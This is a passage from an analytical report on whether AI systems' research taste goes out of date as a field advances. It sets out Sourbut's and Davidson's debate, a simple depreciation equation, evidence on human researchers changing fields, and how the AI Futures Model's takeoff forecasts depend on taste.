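AI judges may also favour familiar ideas. Kanke's AI judges ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so an agent that proposes familiar experiments may score well partly because its judges share that preference. This can't fully explain the improvement in political-science designs, because human graders also preferred the recent models' work.

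The proxy explanation accounts better for the contrast within that test, because each proposal's question and design drew on the same literature and went to the same graders. But the graders disagreed about the questions, which may have hidden real improvement in them. If they disagreed because there is no shared standard, that would also explain why the models' questions didn't improve, since developers would have had no consistent labels to train the models on.

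## Does research taste need fresh experience as the frontier moves?

The tests so far measure a model's taste at one moment. On the rival view, a good judge of research will get worse unless it keeps learning from new experiments. Oliver Sourbut has made the fullest case for this.

### Sourbut's case

Sourbut treats research as exploration, or trying things to find out what happens. A group's rate of progress depends on how many experiments it runs, how much it learns from each one and how well it chooses them. Choosing well takes taste, which Sourbut thinks nobody can get by reasoning alone. Even the best reasoner, with everyone's combined knowledge, would have to run experiments to discover anything new. More thinking would improve the choice of experiments, but Sourbut tentatively expects the benefit of further thinking to shrink quickly until the next result arrives.

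On this account, taste consists of rough models of which experiments are informative, built from experience of earlier experiments. These models generalise only partly. Someone who has watched a hundred training runs will have a feel for which run to try next, but that feel becomes less reliable the more the new runs differ from the old ones. The experience can be second-hand, from textbooks or interviews with experts, though Sourbut thinks people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it.

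Sourbut compares this with play. Evolution gave young animals a sense of fun that draws them towards activities that teach them about their bodies and companions. People have no such instinct for which experiments would reveal how a new material behaves, so they have to learn this from experience with such materials.

Some people seem to be good at research whichever field they work in. Sourbut's explanation is that they are keener to explore, learn more from experience or plan better, which can look like general taste even though they still have to develop their judgment in each field. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from the view that taste itself is general. The best evidence would be a newcomer's choices in the first few weeks, before they have learned much about the field.

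In the last step, research taste depreciates. As results come in, a field moves on to larger models or new kinds of data, which may introduce unfamiliar inputs, change what counts as valuable, or both. Judgment based on the old experience becomes less reliable, and researchers who learn nothing new gradually return to trial and error. Sourbut expects taste to depreciate slowly in steady fields and very quickly in AI.

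### How fast does taste go out of date?

Sourbut doesn't give an equation. This simple one is the report's own:

T_next year = (1 − d) × T_this year + L.

T is the stock of taste in arbitrary units, d is the share that goes out of date each year, and L is the amount gained from each year's new experiments. Suppose an AI system gains 100 units of taste from all the existing textbooks, papers and interviews. The table shows how that stock then changes, with and without new learning.

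| Depreciation (d) | New learning per year (L) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90 | 81 | 72.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 70 | 55 | 47.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 110 | 119 | 127.1 | 200 |

If d is 0.5, a system that stops learning loses most of its taste within three years, much as Lenat's program AM did poorly once it had moved beyond the subjects its rules covered. If d is 0.1, the system keeps almost three-quarters of its taste over the same period, and its developers could retrain it only every few years. People who believe in classical generalisation and people who agree with Sourbut could both accept this equation, and their dispute is largely about the size of d.

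A single d is a simplification, since in Sourbut's account only part of taste lasts. Suppose 30 of the 100 units are general principles that never go out of date, and the other 70 are knowledge of a field that loses half its value each year. The total falls to 65 after one year but is still about 39 after three. Anyone who measured only the first year would estimate d at 0.35 and predict about 27 after three. In the equation, old taste only fades, but some of it may become harmful, like the preference for good small-scale results in the earlier example of concept shift.

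Nobody has directly measured d for research taste. Tong and colleagues tested two judges on papers from the year after the judges' training pairs. Only one lost accuracy, perhaps partly because it lacked recent information that it could have got by reading.

A better test would freeze a judge's parameters, give it the current literature every year, and compare its choices with the results of real experiments. The remaining decline would be the part that reading can't prevent. Sourbut counts reading as second-hand experience, so the test would also measure how well second-hand experience can replace first-hand experience.

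### What happens when researchers change direction

Human careers provide some evidence of how far research ability travels. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents to see what happens when people move away from their previous work. For each paper, they compared the mix of journals it cited with the mix in the same author's earlier papers. If a and b are lists of how often each journal appears in the two sets of references, then

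pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 0 when the mix is unchanged and 1 when the two sets share no journals. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This penalty for larger pivots appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Patents showed a penalty too.

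People might change direction because their old work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. The researchers also looked at moves prompted by outside events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew in scientists from many fields. They found a substantial penalty for these moves too.

We would expect this result if Sourbut were right, because experienced researchers would keep their general habits but have to develop their judgment again in the new field. However, a newcomer with a good question may also lack the technical skill to answer it, miss an important earlier paper, or be unknown to the people who might cite the work. The study can't separate these causes from poor taste. It also measures distance between subjects rather than time, so it doesn't estimate how quickly taste declines for someone who stays in the same field.

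The comparison with AI systems is looser still, because a language model is trained on papers from almost every field and may have no home field. In a closer test, scientists would choose among proposals in a field new to them, and specialists would carry out every proposal, so the scientists' own technical skill and reputation would affect the result much less.

### Relearning taste instead of keeping it

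Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI progress could accelerate, agrees that trained systems transfer poorly but doesn't think this will hold AI back for long. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that learning algorithms can work across domains even when the systems they train don't. A network trained on chess generalises badly to Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm mastered both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to understand string theory.

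So the system doesn't need lasting taste if it can acquire new taste quickly. In the equation, Davidson's optimism depends on L, not on d. A system that learns 100 units a year with d = 0.5 settles at 200, the same level as one that learns 20 units a year with d = 0.1.

AlphaZero only partly supports this. Its algorithm transferred between games, but it had to play millions of games against itself to learn each one. Each of those games was cheap and ended with an undisputed result, whereas a research experiment may cost thousands of dollars and leave people arguing about what it means. Davidson acknowledges that examples of good research taste are much scarcer than examples of good code, and that this could delay the automation of AI research. The optimism applies to the period after AI systems become good enough at AI research to invent better learning algorithms.

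Even then, Davidson expects a setback. When AI systems first match a company's human researchers, they will probably still need many more examples than people do to learn something new. They will make up for this with the enormous amount of human writing about current techniques. If the systems then invent something as important as the transformer, there will be no such writing about it. They could be as good as people at the old techniques but worse at the new ones. Davidson calls this setback a "paradigm tax".

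Adding a description of a new invention to the next model's training data would be of limited help. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, not just from the original paper. An AI system could generate a similar variety of material, but this would take computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. A company might also avoid a promising technique because its models would be bad at using it, which would slow progress.

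Davidson thinks companies can overcome the tax with better learning algorithms, better synthetic data or better in-context learning, and would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of a rapid software-driven acceleration. That estimate is Davidson's judgment, not the output of a model. The essay gives two explanations of why progress would still speed up. In its summary, every new paradigm brings roughly the same tax, so each step takes longer than it would without the tax but can still be faster than the step before. In the main text, the tax mostly goes away after companies first overcome it, because the improved learning methods also work for later techniques. The second explanation is more optimistic, since it requires those methods to transfer to techniques that nobody has invented yet.

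### Is fast learning a form of generalisation?

Davidson and Sourbut had already argued about this in the comments on Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Sourbut warned that a system that had rapidly improved itself might be extremely fast and good at learning, yet start at the level of a human novice in any field with little data. Davidson agreed that such systems would be weakest where they had least experience, but expected them to generalise to chemistry because they would need less data than people and could quickly get as much experience as a human chemist.

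Sourbut replied that it could be misleading to call this generalisation. Sourbut is right by this report's definitions, because classical generalisation rules out further training on the new field. A system that generalises would choose good chemistry experiments on its first day. A fast learner would choose badly at first and improve with each result, so it would make little progress without a laboratory. This difference would hardly matter in practice if learning took only a week, but it would matter a great deal if every result took a year.

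The two also disagreed about how much useful experience an AI system could get. Davidson argued that existing methods could give it more data in a year than a human expert sees in a lifetime. In the 2026 essay, Davidson gives the example of 1,000 people in the same job recording their work for four months, which would add up to about 300 years of experience. Sourbut objected that most such data isn't from the frontier. Web pages and interviews can raise the initial stock of taste, but their value runs out as the field moves. Robots, or people wearing cameras who carry out an AI system's instructions, could provide new experience indefinitely but would take longer to set up.

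Davidson answered with an example about the frontier itself. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance a field by one step, a human expert might see 10 of them, while an AI system could learn from all 1,000 because its copies can share what they see. The stock equation helps to show what this advantage is worth. Suppose each step makes a share δ of existing taste obsolete, and a learner sees n experiments per step and gains s from each. Its taste will settle at

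T* = sn / δ.

If the AI system ran 100 times as many experiments as the expert, it could learn a hundredth as much from each one and still match the expert. The formula doesn't include the frontier's speed, so faster progress does no harm as long as the number of experiments per step stays the same.

Sourbut pointed out that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments, though less than from their own. If the expert learns a tenth as much from each of the other 990 experiments, that equals another 99 of their own, and the AI system's advantage shrinks from 100 to about 9. The AI system's 1,000 experiments may also overlap. In Kanke's study, four different models proposed the same first check for one paper, and copies of a single model could be even more alike. Sourbut concluded that the two of them had basically the same model with slightly different parameters.

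### When experience produces good judgment

More experience doesn't always improve judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, tried to settle when people should trust it. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts such as firefighters, whose quick decisions often work.

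Kahneman and Klein agreed that expert intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough for the cues an expert notices to predict what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Chess players and firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't, however many years they spend at it. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel equally sure of an intuition whether or not they had the chance to learn it properly. A professional's intuitions can be reliable for some parts of a job and unreliable for others.

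Tactical research decisions come much closer to meeting these conditions than strategic ones, because they are more numerous and their results arrive sooner. A researcher may predict hundreds of times whether a training run will become unstable, but choose only a dozen major projects in her career. We could reasonably trust her judgement about the training run, but would have much less reason to trust her judgement about the project. Davidson's 1,000 experiments per step would give an AI system plenty of practice at tactical decisions but far less at strategic ones, since running more copies doesn't make a five-year result arrive sooner.

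Depreciation makes slow feedback more damaging. Suppose a project yields a lesson about which questions are worth asking, but only after three years. If the lesson would have been worth 20 units at the start, it is worth 2.5 by then at d = 0.5 and 14.6 at d = 0.1. In a field that changes quickly enough, strategic taste may never build up, in people or in machines. This would help explain why AI safety experts agreed so little about which proposals were better before they discussed them, although poor information or different values could also produce that result.

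Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A laboratory head could make a similar mistake by giving the most staff and compute to the projects she likes, then taking their success as proof of her taste. An AI system that controlled a research budget would have the same problem unless it sometimes funded projects it rated poorly.

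### Taste as a quantity that rises with AI progress

By contrast, the AI Futures Model, the forecast that Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into, has no separate term for experience, and an AI system's taste in the model doesn't decline when the field moves. Taste rises with effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets the median AI company researcher's taste to 1 and a top researcher's to about 3.7, so the top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment.

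Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, says in a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP's *50*) that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by perhaps only 15 times in their model, because a company would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Better taste gets more out of the same computing power, so the forecasters expect any very fast acceleration to come mostly from taste.

Whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration depends on two numbers. When software efficiency improves tenfold, better taste multiplies research effort by 10^M. To get the next tenfold improvement, the company needs 10^β times as much accumulated research. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed takes

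b = 2^(β/M − 1)

times as long as the previous one. The doublings therefore get faster if M is greater than β. With the 2025 median values, M is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The forecasters were very unsure of these values, and in 38% of their simulations the doublings got faster.

Sourbut objected in a comment that the model seems to treat taste as a general competence, when it is a stock that people build up through experiments and then lose. Adding this loss to the formula shows that a moderate amount could turn an acceleration into a slowdown. Suppose M is 0.40, so that each doubling takes 14% less time than the last. If the movement of the frontier cancels a third of the gain in taste, M falls to 0.27 and each doubling takes 13% longer. The model does allow for ideas becoming harder to find, through β, but that can happen without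 judgment going out of date, and vice versa.

Companies keep training new models on newer data, so if each new model has better taste than the last, that improvement is already net of depreciation. The forecasters can reasonably extrapolate it while the conditions behind it last. The paradigm tax is a reason to think they might not, since new models would lose the human writing that has kept them up to date. The forecasters also estimate how fast taste improves from how quickly AI moved through the human range on other measures. If those measures were fixed tests, they would miss depreciation, because the right answers to a fixed test don't change.

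Another commenter questioned how far the taste scale extends. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, the formula implies that an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much. There is no way to check that figure, because no researcher that good has been observed.

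The forecasters have revised the model several times since 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected date for fully automated coding about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported preliminary results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable results. In response, Lifland raised the rate at which taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 and the top researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. With everything else unchanged, these two revisions would raise M by about 16% and cut the 20% slowdown per doubling to about 7%. A fairly small change in measured taste can therefore bring the forecast close to the point where progress accelerates.

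The August version of the model still assumed that progress on data would keep pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland allowed for data bottlenecks by moving the final forecast later by hand. The AI Futures Project also added to the model the time it takes to train a new system before a software improvement can take effect, which made the fastest accelerations less likely.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the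 acceleration. This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much of the speedup could come from faster coding rather than better taste. The evidence also comes from a period when models could still learn from a large body of human writing about the techniques they were using.
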